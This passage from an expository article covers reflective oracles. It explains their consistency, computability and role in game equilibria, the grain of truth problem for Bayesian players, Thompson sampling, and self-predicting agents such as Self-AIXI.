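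This definition is circular because the oracle's answers affect how programs behave, and their behavior determines which answers are correct. An oracle is reflective only if its answers are correct about programs that have received those answers.

### A program that does the opposite of its forecast

The hardest program to predict is one that consults its predictor and does the opposite. Suppose the predictor is an oracle, and a program asks it whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2. The program outputs 0 if the oracle answers yes and 1 if it answers no. If the oracle answers yes with probability y, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − y.

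1. If 1 − y is greater than 1/2, the oracle must always answer yes. Then y = 1 and the program never outputs 1, which is a contradiction.
2. If 1 − y is less than 1/2, the oracle must always answer no. Then y = 0 and the program always outputs 1, which is also a contradiction.
3. The only remaining possibility is that 1 − y equals 1/2. The oracle may then randomise, and y = 1/2 is consistent.

As Leike and colleagues point out, every reflective oracle must therefore answer this query at random, giving each answer with probability 1/2. The program does the opposite of whatever answer it gets, so it outputs 1 half the time, and the forecast of 1/2 is correct.

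The oracle doesn't always have to toss a fair coin. The table shows the only consistent answer for three programs designed to refute forecasts about themselves.

| Program | Probability that the oracle answers yes | Probability that the program outputs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Asks once about a threshold of 1/2 and does the opposite | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Asks once about a threshold of 0.9 and does the opposite | 0.1 | 0.9 |
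| Asks twice about a threshold of 1/2 and outputs 1 only if both answers are no | 0.293 | 0.5 |

In the last row, both answers are no with probability (1 − y)², which must equal 1/2. So y = 1 − 1/√2, which is irrational even though every number in the program is rational.

### Recovering a probability from yes-or-no answers

A program can find the probability behind the oracle's answers by binary search, which halves the range of possible values with each query. For example, if T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, the search converges on 0.3.

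| Threshold | Answer | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | No | 0 to 0.5 |
| 1/4 | Yes | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 3/8 | No | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 5/16 | No | 0.25 to 0.3125 |
| 9/32 | Yes | 0.28125 to 0.3125 |

After 20 queries the range is about a millionth wide. If a threshold equals the true probability, the answer may be random, but the search still converges because the true value is an endpoint of both halves. Wyeth and colleagues note that the search uses only T's description, without running T, so it takes the same number of queries however long T would run.

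This search doesn't help a contrary program. If the program makes 20 queries to estimate its own probability of outputting 1, then outputs 1 only if the estimate is below 1/2, its output depends only on the first answer. It therefore behaves exactly like the program that makes only one query. It can estimate its probability to any precision, but it can't determine whether that probability is exactly 1/2.

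The oracle also answers queries about programs that may never halt. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer yes for thresholds below 0.3 and no for thresholds above 0.5. Leike and colleagues' definition lets it give any answer in between, so a binary search over thresholds can end at a random point, and the average result serves as the forecast. Wyeth and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which the oracle must answer yes below a single cutoff from 0.3 to 0.5 and no above it.

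A cutoff of 0.42, for example, gives a forecast of 0.42 for output 1 and 0.58 for output 0, which divides the missing probability of 0.2 between the two outputs. If two programs simulate each other and never produce an output, the cutoff can be anywhere from 0 to 1, so a yes answer doesn't show that a program halts. Leike and colleagues prove that no program can use reflective oracles in general to solve the halting problem.

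### Matching pennies between two machines

An agent can choose its action with a single query. Fallenstein and colleagues give each agent a comparison program to ask about. If u(1) and u(0) are the rewards from actions 1 and 0, on a scale from 0 to 1, the comparison program outputs 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2.

When the rewards depend on chance or on other agents, this formula applies to their averages. The probability is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 earns more on average than action 0. The agent asks whether the probability exceeds 1/2, then takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if not.

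In the simplest example, action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15. In units of $20, these rewards are 1 and 0.75, so the comparison program outputs 1 with probability 0.375. The oracle answers no, and the agent takes the $20. An agent that searches for proofs can lose money in the similar five-and-ten problem. The comparison program avoids this by replacing the agent's output with each action in turn and calculating what would follow, as causal decision theory does.

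In a game, the comparison program has to run the opponent's program to work out the rewards. This doesn't start an endless chain, because the opponent's program makes only one query and acts on the answer.

Suppose both players in matching pennies are programs of this kind, and heads is action 1. Let a be the matcher's probability of heads and b the mismatcher's. The matcher earns b from heads and 1 − b from tails, so its comparison program outputs 1 with probability b. The mismatcher earns 1 − a from heads and a from tails, so its comparison program outputs 1 with probability 1 − a.

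1. If b is above 1/2, the matcher gets the answer yes and always plays heads. The mismatcher then always plays tails, so b is 0, a contradiction.
2. If b is below 1/2, the matcher always plays tails. The mismatcher then always plays heads, so b is 1, another contradiction.
3. So b is exactly 1/2. The mismatcher is therefore getting random answers, which the oracle may give only if 1 − a equals 1/2. So a is also 1/2.

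Each program takes whichever action the oracle indicates and has no instruction to toss a coin, so all the randomness in their play comes from the oracle. The oracle therefore explains why both play heads exactly half the time, which self-interest alone does not. The oracle randomises separately for each query, so a player learns nothing from its own answer about which side the other will play.

### When several answers are consistent

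Matching pennies has only one equilibrium, so every reflective oracle leads to the same play. Other games can have several equilibria, and the oracle then determines which one is played. Suppose Ann and Bob want to meet but can't contact each other, and each goes to either the café or the library. They get 1 each if they meet at the café, 0.5 each if they meet at the library and 0 if they miss each other. Both use the program described above, with the café as action 1.

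If Bob goes to the café with probability b, Ann earns b on average by going there and 0.5(1 − b) by going to the library. The café is better when b is above 1/3, and Bob's calculation is the same. Three sets of answers are consistent:

| The oracle's answer to each player | Probability that each goes to the café | Average payoff for each |
|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 1 | 1 |
| Yes with probability 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
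| Always no | 0 | 0.5 |

All three oracles forecast correctly. With the middle oracle, Ann and Bob miss each other four times out of nine and earn less than if they always went to the library. But neither can do better by ignoring the oracle's answer, since the other's behaviour makes the two places equally good.

The programs don't determine which of these outcomes occurs. Wyeth and colleagues write that a reflective oracle "selects a commonly-known fixed point" of the players' beliefs about one another. If Ann used an oracle that always answers yes and Bob used one that always answers no, they would never meet, and both forecasts would be wrong. Sharing an oracle therefore gives the players some of the prior agreement that a theory of mutual prediction was supposed to do without.

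Fallenstein and colleagues prove that in any one-shot game between such programs, the probabilities with which the programs act form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle's answers to their queries meet the two conditions. For every Nash equilibrium, however bad for the players, there is also a reflective oracle that makes the programs play it. The proof covers players with two actions, but a player with more can compare two of them, compare the better one with a third, and so on.

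In this model, an opponent is one of the programs that make up an agent's environment, and the theorem shows that equilibrium follows from each agent choosing well in that environment. Game theory normally starts instead with a list of players and treats their choices as a separate kind of thing from the rest of the world.

With any reflective oracle, two agents of this kind both defect in a single prisoner's dilemma, even if they run identical programs. Each agent compares its own actions while holding its opponent's fixed, and defection earns more whatever the opponent does. Two FairBots would cooperate, because each one's action depends on a proof about the other.

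### Why a reflective oracle exists

The definition places conditions on the answers to infinitely many queries at once, and answering one query consistently might make the answer to another inconsistent. To show that all the conditions can be met together, Fallenstein and colleagues apply a fixed-point theorem to two infinite tables. One lists the probability that the oracle answers yes to each query, and the other lists the probability that each program will output 1 from each stage of its computation.

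The tables may start with any values. A rule then revises them:

- For a query about T with threshold p, the new probability of yes is 1 if the table gives T a probability above p, and 0 if it gives T a probability below p. If the two are equal, any value is allowed.
- For a program that is about to halt, the new probability of output 1 is 1 or 0, depending on what it outputs.
- For a program that is about to take an ordinary step, the new value is the old value for the program after that step.
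- For a program that is about to toss a coin or query the oracle, the new value is the average over the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. For a query, the weights come from the table of answers.

A pair of tables that the rule can leave unchanged describes a reflective oracle. The infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem, which Ky Fan proved in 1952, guarantees that such a pair exists. The proof works only if the oracle can randomise freely at equality. If the oracle had to give a definite answer there, the only allowed probabilities would be 0 and 1, and the theorem would not apply.

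The rule compares a program's value only with its value one step later, so it can be applied without waiting for the program to finish. If a program loops forever, the rule requires only that its value stay the same from one step to the next. Any number satisfies this, so the oracle can assign the program any forecast.

### An oracle that a program can approach

The proof gives no way of finding the tables. Leike and colleagues showed in 2016 that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, so an ordinary program can produce guesses that converge to its answers. The program starts with a numbered list of all possible queries and proceeds in stages:

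1. At stage k, it guesses the oracle's probability of answering yes for each of the first k queries. The guesses are multiples of 1/2^k, so at stage 3 they are 0, 1/8, 2/8 and so on up to 1.
2. It runs every program in those queries for k steps and adds up the probabilities of the outputs that have appeared. When one of these programs queries the oracle, the current guess supplies the answer, with an allowance for rounding. If the query isn't among the first k, the run stops.
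3. If the outputs already contradict one of the guesses, it rejects the whole set. Otherwise it moves on to stage k + 1, where it adds a query and may adjust each earlier guess by at most 1/2^(k+1).
4. If every set of guesses at the next stage fails, it goes back and tries a different set at an earlier stage.

Each stage has finitely many sets of guesses, from 3 at stage 1 to 729 at stage 3 and about 10^30 at stage 10, so the search can return to any stage only finitely many times. It can't run out of options, because a reflective oracle exists and its rounded answers pass every test. Each guess therefore converges, and the limits form a reflective oracle.

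The order of the search can decide which equilibrium the players reach. Suppose Ann's and Bob's queries about the café come first on the list. A search that tries low probabilities first will settle on the library, and one that tries high probabilities first will settle on the café. Two players who run the same search in the same order will approach the same oracle, but their answers may differ if they stop at different stages.

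Nobody can tell, for every query, when the current guess is good enough to use. Suppose an early query concerns a program that counts to a trillion and then outputs 1. The guess "no" passes every test for the first trillion stages, and the search may base many other guesses on it. When the program produces its output, the search has to discard "no" and every guess based on it. A player who consulted the search before then would have had no sign that this would happen.

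No method can remove this problem. Suppose an ordinary program could calculate, to within 1/3, the probability that the oracle answers yes to any query. A contrary program could then calculate this probability for the query "do I output 1 with probability greater than 1/2?" and output 0 if the result was above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. This program never randomises, so a reflective oracle must answer the query correctly with certainty. An accuracy of 1/3 is enough to tell a certain yes from a certain no, so the program always does the opposite of the oracle's answer, which is a contradiction. The earlier contrary programs caused no contradiction because they received only the oracle's random answers and could not calculate the probabilities of those answers.

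Other reflective oracles are harder still to compute. Wyeth and colleagues point out that an oracle's freedom over programs that never halt lets it encode anything. For example, its forecasts for an endless list of such programs could form a sequence of digits that no program can approach even in the limit. A player with that oracle could then predict an opponent who plays heads or tails according to the same digits. Which opponents a player can predict therefore depends on which reflective oracle the players share.

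These results concern the answers an oracle can give about known programs. Leike and colleagues also use an oracle for agents that have to learn which other agents they are facing.

### The cost of finding an equilibrium

In a one-shot game with finitely many players and actions, the players need answers to only a few queries. An ordinary program can find these to any chosen accuracy within a known time, though that time may be very long. One method for two players is to list the sets of actions that each might play with positive probability, then check every pair of sets to see whether suitable probabilities exist. There are nine pairs to check if each player has two actions, and more than a trillion if each has 20.

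In 1994 the computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou defined PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution, though it may be hard to find. A typical problem involves a network of one-way paths that never branch or merge, and a short program that gives the points immediately before and after any point. One path starts at a known point, and the task is to find another point where a path starts or ends. Such a point must exist because the path from the known point has to end somewhere. But if the program labels points with 100 binary digits, the network can have about 10^30 points, and following the path could take almost that many steps.

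A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to this class and a fast (polynomial-time) method for it would give one for every other problem in the class. In 2005 and 2006, Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium in games with several players is PPAD-complete, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended this to two players. Approximating the fixed points in Brouwer's theorem is also PPAD-complete. Nobody has found a fast method for any of these problems, or proved that none exists.

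Some games are much easier. Fast methods can solve any two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss, such as matching pennies.

A program that queries the oracle about itself raises the same difficulty as a game. Fallenstein and colleagues show how to turn a finite set of queries into a game whose equilibria give consistent answers, provided that the programs make a limited number of queries and only about one another. Each query becomes a player, whose probability of choosing action 1 is the oracle's probability of answering yes. Other players choose independently with the same probability, one for each time a program might repeat the query. To keep the probabilities equal, each of these players plays a variant of matching pennies against an additional player.

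The contrary program that makes its query twice becomes a game with five players: one for the query, two copiers and the copiers' two opponents. In every equilibrium, the player for the query chooses action 1 with probability 1 − 1/√2. This number is irrational, so a computer that works in fractions can only approximate it. For games with three or more players, the PPAD results therefore concern approximate equilibria.

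Finding a good equilibrium can be harder than finding just any equilibrium. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved that it is NP-hard to determine whether a two-player game has an equilibrium that gives the players at least a certain payoff. Nobody knows a fast method that solves every case of an NP-hard problem. Ann and Bob can easily see that the café is their best meeting place, but in a game with hundreds of actions, a designer who wanted an oracle to select the best equilibrium might be unable to find it.

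## Does a shared oracle solve the grain of truth problem?

A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that a player can name, but in a repeated game a player usually doesn't know which program the opponent is running and has to learn this from the opponent's actions. A Bayesian player needs a prior that gives some weight to the opponent's actual strategy, and the opponent may be another Bayesian with the same problem. In 2016 Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and a colleague used a reflective oracle to build a class of strategies for such priors. Leike and Taylor later completed the construction with Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter.

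### A list of strategies

Suppose all the players share one reflective oracle, and let the class contain every strategy that a coin-tossing program can carry out using the oracle. A program may ignore the oracle, so the class includes every strategy that ordinary software can carry out. These include tit-for-tat and the best response that defects first and may later cooperate. Kalai and Lehrer's small class lacked this best response once tit-for-tat was added.

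To calculate with a prior over the class, a player needs a list of its members. Programs are easy to list, for example from shortest to longest, but some of them run forever in certain situations instead of returning an action. No ordinary program can list exactly the deterministic strategies that always return an action. If one could, a new program could play the opposite of strategy 1 in round 1, the opposite of strategy 2 in round 2, and so on. It would always return an action but differ from every strategy on the list.

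The oracle solves this problem by turning every program into a strategy. If a program might run forever, the oracle's forecasts divide that probability among the possible actions. Wyeth and colleagues call the result the program's completion. Completion does not change programs that always return an action, so completing every program gives a list of all the strategies in the class, with some repetitions.

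The diagonal argument no longer produces a strategy outside the list. A program can still query the oracle in round t about program t and play the opposite of the answer. But this program is on the list, say at number 812. In round 812 it queries the oracle about its own action, the oracle returns a random answer, and the program plays heads with probability 1/2.

If the oracle is limit-computable, so is every strategy in the class. The class contains some strategies that no ordinary program can carry out. Without them, it would not contain the best responses of players whose uncertainty covers the whole class.

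### Best responses and ties

Suppose Ann knows the rules of a repeated game and can use the oracle to compute a forecast of Bob's actions after any history. To choose between heads and tails, she needs to compare the total discounted reward she can expect after each if she plays as well as possible afterwards. She can calculate these totals to any accuracy by looking far enough ahead. If each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before and rewards lie between 0 and 1, rounds after the next 66 contribute less than 0.1% of the maximum total.

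This is enough to find the better action if there is one, but as with exact AIXI, no amount of accuracy can settle a tie. Ann can instead query the oracle as agents do in one-shot games, with the expected totals in place of the immediate rewards. If the actions tie, the oracle may answer randomly, but either action is then a best response.

Wyeth and colleagues prove that this method works, so the class contains a best response to any opponent in it, though that response may randomise. Ann also has best responses that never randomise, such as playing heads at every tie. To follow one, she would have to recognise a tie, and Leike and colleagues note that these responses are typically outside the class.

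If the players know each other's programs, each can put the others' programs into this procedure. The programs refer to one another, but the procedure always finishes because each program only queries the oracle and never runs another program. The resulting strategies form a Nash equilibrium of the whole repeated game, and they are also best responses after histories that never occur. Players who don't know each other's programs have to learn, and for that they need a forecast that covers the entire class.

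### A mixture that belongs to its own class

Ann could form this forecast as a Bayesian mixture of all the strategies on the list. This is simple if she can compute the weights and they sum to 1. For example, program i could have weight 1/(i(i + 1)), which gives 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. The oracle then lets her compute the mixture, so the mixture is itself a strategy in the class.

Weights based on program length, like Solomonoff's, are harder to use. A program can find only rising lower bounds on them, and they may sum to less than 1. To forecast Bob's next action, Ann has to divide the mixture's probability of the history plus that action by its probability of the history alone. She can approach both numbers from below, but their ratio may go up or down as her estimates improve. She therefore has no lower bound from which to build a program that takes each action with the right probability.

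Wyeth and colleagues avoid the division by using a program, Q, that refers to its own description. In each round, Q takes three steps:

1. It asks the oracle about itself to find the probability that its own completed forecasts gave to the history so far.
2. For each possible next action, it finds rising lower bounds on the mixture's probability of the history followed by that action, and divides them by the number from step 1.
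3. It outputs each action with the resulting probability. If these probabilities sum to less than 1, it sometimes runs forever, and the oracle completes the forecast.

Step 1 concerns only earlier rounds, so the definition isn't circular, and Q never runs a copy of itself.

Suppose there are only two hypotheses about Bob. One says that he always plays heads and has weight 0.3, and the other says that he tosses a fair coin and has weight 0.2. These weights sum to 0.5, so half of the total weight is missing. The last column of the table shows one choice the oracle could make.

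| Round | History | Q outputs heads | Q outputs tails | Q runs forever | Completed forecast of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 2 | Heads | 0.35/0.60 = 0.58 | 0.05/0.60 = 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.70 |

The completed forecasts give two heads in a row a probability of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, compared with 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.35 under the original mixture. Completion can only add probability, so Q's completed forecasts always give a history at least as much probability as the mixture does, and therefore at least 0.3 times its probability under the hypothesis that Bob always plays heads. In general, for every strategy in the class, they give each history at least a fixed fraction of its probability under that strategy. This property, called dominance, limits the number of errors that Solomonoff's forecaster M makes. M is more powerful than the computable processes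 it learns, but Q's completed forecasts belong to the class that they dominate.

### Bayesian players in a known game

Suppose Ann and Bob each use Q's completed forecasts as their prior for the other and play a best response from the class. Then each one's actual strategy has positive weight in the other's prior, which is the grain of truth that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem requires.

Wyeth and colleagues conclude that these players come to play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium. The theorem covers any game of the kind Kalai and Lehrer studied, provided its payoffs are computable. For every ε above 0, there is almost surely a round after which play closely resembles an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. In matching pennies, players who care very little about later rounds end up playing heads and tails with nearly equal probability. Wyeth and colleagues find this surprising because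 a Bayesian never has to randomise to play optimally, and the randomness here comes from the oracle's answers at ties.

Leike and colleagues stated a similar result in 2016, as an immediate consequence of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. According to Wyeth and colleagues, Leike's group "did not fully correctly formulate or prove" a solution to the original problem. Leike and colleagues built a mixture of environments but never explicitly constructed the required class of strategies. They also said that every player has to know that the others are Bayesian, which is unnecessary because a player with this prior can learn to predict any strategy in the class. Wyeth and colleagues construct this class and extend the oracle from two possible outputs to any finite number. They also stop describing certain forecasts as lower semicomputable with an oracle, because the oracle's random answers make it unclear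 whether a program could find rising lower bounds on them.

### Players who do not know the game

A player may also have to learn the payoffs, or even whether there are other players. Leike and colleagues give such a player a prior over every environment that a program can generate using the oracle. If Bob's strategy is in the class and a program can compute the rules, "matching pennies against Bob" is one of these environments. Ann's prior therefore contains a grain of truth, although she may not know Bob exists. The oracle now has to complete forecasts of observations as well as actions, so Wyeth and colleagues use a version that handles the two separately.

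A grain of truth doesn't guarantee good play in this setting. In an example from Leike and colleagues, the matcher repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the mismatcher always plays heads. The matcher wins two thirds of the rounds and the mismatcher one third. Each could win every round by responding to the other's pattern, but both can be Bayesian players choosing what they believe is best.

Suppose the mismatcher gives probability 0.1 to the true environment and 0.9 to one that behaves identically as long as the mismatcher plays heads, but gives it reward 0 forever if it ever plays tails. The expected average reward per round is then at most 0.1 if it plays tails and about 1/3 if it always plays heads. As long as it plays heads, both environments assign the same probabilities to its observations, so its beliefs stay at 0.1 and 0.9. The matcher can have a similar belief about leaving its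 own pattern, and then neither player will ever make the move that would correct its mistake.

A mismatcher who knew the rules of matching pennies could not believe this, because tossing a fair coin earns 1/2 on average whatever the opponent does. The convergence theorem for Bayesian players therefore requires them to know the game.

For unknown games, both papers use Thompson sampling, a method that William Thompson published in 1933. The player repeats three steps:

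1. Draw one environment at random, each with its current probability.
2. Follow a best policy for that environment for a block of rounds.
3. Update the probabilities on everything observed, and draw again.

Each block lasts until the total weight of the remaining rounds falls to a fraction ε of what it was at the start of the block, and ε shrinks towards 0 over time. If each round has 0.9 times the weight of the one before, a block lasts 22 rounds when ε is 0.1 and 44 rounds when it is 0.01. A player who changed plans every round might never carry out an experiment that takes several rounds.

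In the example, a mismatcher who uses Thompson sampling has a 10% chance of drawing the true environment at the start of each block. If it does and the matcher still repeats heads, heads, tails, the mismatcher plays tails, tails, heads and wins. Its first win with tails disproves the belief that playing tails gives 0 forever. The probability of never drawing the true environment in 50 blocks is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

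A strategy has to give action probabilities based on the history alone, so it can't store the environment drawn at the start of a block. Wyeth and colleagues therefore have the player infer the draw from its own recent actions. For example, one draw might lead the player to play heads throughout the block and another to play tails. If it has just played tails, it will continue with tails. This version of Thompson sampling belongs to the class if the player can compute the prior's weights and they sum to 1, which excludes the usual weights based on program length. If the weights sum to less than 1, a draw may fail to return any environment, and Wyeth and colleagues have not found a way to fix this with the oracle.

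If every player uses Thompson sampling in this way, the probability that each is playing an ε-best response approaches 1, for every ε above 0. This holds in any game a program can generate, including games that never repeat, and some limit-computable strategies achieve it in all of them. The guarantee is weaker than the one for known games in that it allows players to keep making occasional bad choices, as long as these become rarer.

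It also measures players only against what they can still achieve. If playing tails really did lead to a reward of 0 forever, Thompson sampling would probably find this out by playing tails. Every policy would then earn 0, so the player would count as playing a best response. A player who defects against grim trigger to see what happens, and then keeps defecting, would also count as playing a best response. Leike and colleagues add that players don't generally learn what would happen in situations they never reach.

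### How the class avoids the impossibility results

Nachbar proved that learnability, caution, symmetry, purity and consistency can't all hold in games such as matching pennies. Wyeth and colleagues' class of strategies violates purity, which requires every strategy that randomises to have a deterministic counterpart in the class that takes only actions the original might take.

The program that plays the opposite of program t in round t has no such counterpart. If program 57 is deterministic, the oracle gives a definite answer about it, so the contrary program is certain to play the opposite of program 57's action in round 57. The same is true of every other deterministic program on the list in its own round.

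The other conditions hold. Learnability follows from dominance, and consistency holds because the class contains best responses. The class also satisfies caution and symmetry, because a program that can carry out a strategy can also carry out any computable variation of it, such as swapping heads and tails. Nachbar's proof replaces a randomised best response with a deterministic one, which the opponent can then learn to defeat. In this class, the replacement may require more computing power than any player has.

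Foster and Young's impossibility result depends on drawing the payoffs from a continuous range, which almost never produces the exact ties that a rational player needs in order to randomise. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, so the payoffs can't vary by arbitrary real numbers. Programs can compute only countably many payoffs, and a draw from a continuous range has probability 0 of landing on any of them. The two theorems therefore concern different payoffs, and both can be true.

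Wyeth and colleagues add that the oracle can create exact ties through its choices about programs that never return an action. With the slightly altered payoffs used earlier to illustrate Foster and Young's argument, the matcher is indifferent only when it forecasts heads with probability exactly 997/2002 (about 0.498). Suppose programs that always return an action have 95% of the current weight and together forecast heads with probability 0.497. The oracle chooses the forecasts of the other 5%, so it can set the overall forecast anywhere from 0.472 to 0.522, including exactly 997/2002.

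This explanation depends on freedom in what the oracle forecasts for a program that runs forever. That freedom is otherwise hard to defend, because nothing about such a program makes one forecast more correct than another. Because of the same freedom, the strategies in the class, beyond the computable ones, depend on which oracle the players have.

### Where would the players get the same oracle?

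Two of the three researchers behind the 2016 paper worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2016), described the result as resolving a longstanding open problem in game theory and added that agents could now converge to equilibrium "by their own faculties (rather than by fiat or assumption)".

The second claim goes too far, because the proofs assume that all the players use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and write that it is hard to see how anyone could justify it. If Bob used a different reflective oracle, his best response might not be in Ann's class. Her prior would then give his strategy zero weight, and neither convergence theorem would apply. The theorems do answer Kalai and Lehrer's mathematical question by providing a large class of strategies that contains its own best responses, but the players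 still need to agree on an oracle before they can use that class.

Wyeth and colleagues offer several partial defences:

- Ann's opponents don't have to use an oracle. Her class contains every strategy that an ordinary program can carry out, whichever reflective oracle she has, so she can learn to predict any opponent of that kind.
- People can't reason about each other forever, so their reasoning must stop somewhere. A reflective oracle is one possible model of how it stops.
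- An agent that predicts its own future actions can reasonably use one oracle for itself and its environment.
- More speculatively, members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind might share something that works like an oracle.

The first defence doesn't help when Ann's opponent is a similar Bayesian, because that opponent's best response generally requires an oracle. Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether the classes for different reflective oracles share any strategies beyond the computable ones. If they don't, players with unrelated oracles are guaranteed a grain of truth only about opponents simpler than themselves.

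### How long would convergence take?

Neither theorem gives a round by which players will be close to equilibrium. In a known game, the weight Ann's prior gives Bob's strategy limits her total error, but her errors can come at any time. A short program can play like tit-for-tat for a trillion rounds and then defect forever, so a long record of accurate forecasts doesn't show that the errors are over.

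Thompson sampling can also take very long to start. If the mismatcher who fears playing tails gives the true environment a probability of one in a million, it will take about a million blocks on average to draw that environment. If the first block lasts 22 rounds, this would take more than 22 million rounds, because the blocks keep getting longer.

These results assume that the players already have the oracle's answers. Leike and colleagues call their solution purely theoretical, but argue that the existence of limit-computable strategies suggests practical methods could follow. A real player would have to act on preliminary guesses at the answers in every round, with no general way to tell which ones will change. The theorems are about the strategies that these guesses approach, and don't guarantee that players who act on the guesses will converge.

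### Later work

The completed paper is dated September 2024, and Wyeth announced it on the forum LessWrong on 26 August 2025. A list of Wyeth's posts shows no comments on the announcement. A later correction removes a mistaken reference to the oracle from one proof in the appendix, which is for a theorem about programs without an oracle.

Meulemans and colleagues use a narrower oracle, which answers questions only about the forecasts of a single Bayesian mixture. The mixture's hypotheses are programs that can query the same oracle. They prove that such an oracle exists, including for a mixture with Solomonoff's weights. They designed it to give agents a grain of truth about each other, but the agents still have to query the same oracle.

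Kusum studies what a reflective forecaster can learn about a process that is partly outside its class. Suppose Bob uses a different oracle but repeats his previous coin in every even-numbered round. The unnormalised version of Solomonoff's forecaster may never fully learn this kind of rule if the other coins are chosen to mislead it. Kusum proves that the reflective forecaster's probability for the correct coin in the even rounds approaches 1, whatever Bob does in the odd rounds. A similar result holds if the rule only limits a probability, such as Bob playing heads with probability between 0.6 and 0.8 after every tail.

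Kusum also proves that the forecasts are calibrated on every sequence. If Ann keeps giving heads a probability close to 0.7, heads will come up in close to 70% of those rounds in the long run. This holds even if Bob's strategy is outside her class, so a mismatch between oracles does less damage than the convergence theorems alone suggest. But calibrated forecasts can still miss a pattern. If Bob's coins follow his own oracle and half of them are heads, Ann could forecast 1/2 in every round and be perfectly calibrated, while a player with Bob's oracle might predict every coin.

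Kusum also proves that the class has an optimal forecaster whose forecasts contain enough information to compute every hypothesis in the class. Players could therefore share this forecaster's predictions instead of the oracle. Kusum leaves open whether the forecaster that Wyeth and colleagues constructed has this property.

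## What changes when an agent also has to predict itself?

Ann's prior covers only Bob's strategies, because she chooses her own actions and doesn't need to forecast them. But if Bob is forecasting them, she has to consider what he expects of her in order to predict him. Suppose he cooperates whenever he thinks she is more likely than not to cooperate. If his forecasts are good, her best guide to what he expects is an honest forecast of her own behaviour.

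Demski and Garrabrant use the term "embedded agency" for the situation of an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. AIXI's hypotheses about the world don't include AIXI itself. If other agents have studied AIXI's program or run copies of it, the hypotheses leave out something that those agents' behaviour depends on.

### An agent that forecasts its own actions

In 2023 Elliot Catt and others proposed Self-AIXI, which replaces most of AIXI's planning with self-prediction. AIXI works out the best action for every situation it might later face. With two actions and two possible observations per round, looking ten rounds ahead involves about a million histories. Self-AIXI keeps a second Bayesian mixture, over the policies it might itself be following, and takes three steps in each round:

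1. For each available action, it forecasts the total reward from taking that action now and then behaving as the policy mixture predicts.
2. It takes the action with the highest forecast.
3. It updates its beliefs about the environment on the new observation, and its beliefs about its own policy on the action it took.

The forecast in step 1 is about how the agent will behave, not the best possible behaviour. Meulemans and colleagues note that such forecasts are usually much easier to approximate.

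Suppose Self-AIXI knows that its opponent in the repeated prisoner's dilemma plays grim trigger, and each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. It wrongly expects itself to defect from the next round onwards. Defecting now would earn 14 in total, with 5 now and 9 from later rounds. Cooperating now and defecting from the next round would earn 3 + 0.9 × 14 = 15.6, so it cooperates. In the next round it makes the same comparison and cooperates again. As it gradually learns to expect its own cooperation, the total it predicts from cooperating now rises towards 30, which is what cooperating forever would earn.

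The agent starts with a poor forecast of its own behaviour and adds one step of planning. Once the forecast includes that step, adding another amounts to two steps of planning, and so on. Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's behaviour approaches AIXI's under certain assumptions.

Two of those assumptions turned out to be problems. The first is that the agent's forecasts of its own actions become accurate. The theory guarantees this if the policy mixture gives positive weight to the policy Self-AIXI follows, but Catt and colleagues did not prove that it does. Self-AIXI picks the best action according to its mixtures, so its policy could fall outside its own class of policies, as AIXI falls outside its class of environments. Meulemans and colleagues closed this gap with reflective oracles, which let a program make queries about its own output. Wyeth and colleagues independently did the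 same, constructing a self-predicting agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy.

The second assumption is that the agent's predictions of itself are not much worse after actions it would not take than after actions it would. If each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the shortfall from optimal play may be at most about 11% larger on average after the actions it would not take. Catt and colleagues conjectured that this assumption holds for every reasonable class of hypotheses.

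An agent can miss a large reward because it mispredicts its own actions. Suppose pulling a lever once gives a reward of −1, and pulling it again in the next round gives 100. If the agent thinks it would make the second pull with probability only 0.01, the discounted reward it expects from that pull is 0.9 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.9. This is less than the 1 it would lose on the first pull, so it never pulls the lever. After one pull it would in fact pull again, because the reward would then be immediate, but it never reaches that situation and so never corrects its prediction. Planning two steps ahead would solve this problem, but not the same problem with a lever that needs three pulls.

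Meulemans and colleagues disprove the conjecture by proving that an agent with Solomonoff's weights and any fixed number of planning steps can fail to reach optimal play, even if it gave the truth positive weight from the start. The proof depends on a particular choice of environment and of the programming language that determines the weights, so it doesn't show that such failures are common.

### Beliefs about a world that contains the agent

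Self-AIXI updates its beliefs about its own policy using only its actions, and its beliefs about the environment using only its observations. The agent therefore learns nothing about an opponent from its own decision to cooperate, even if the opponent runs the same program. Meulemans and colleagues replace the separate mixtures over policies and environments with a single mixture over "universes", which are programs that generate the agent's whole history of actions and observations. The agent gives more weight to universes that made its latest action likely, and this can change what it expects other agents to do.

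In a single prisoner's dilemma, let p be the probability that Bob cooperates if Ann does, and q the probability that he cooperates if she doesn't. With the usual payoffs, Ann expects 3p from cooperating and 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q from defecting. Cooperation is better when

3p > 1 + 4q.

If p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, cooperating earns 2.7 and defecting earns 1.8. If her action is no evidence about Bob's, p equals q, and defecting always earns 1 + p more. If she is certain that Bob will do as she does, p = 1 and q = 0, so cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 1.

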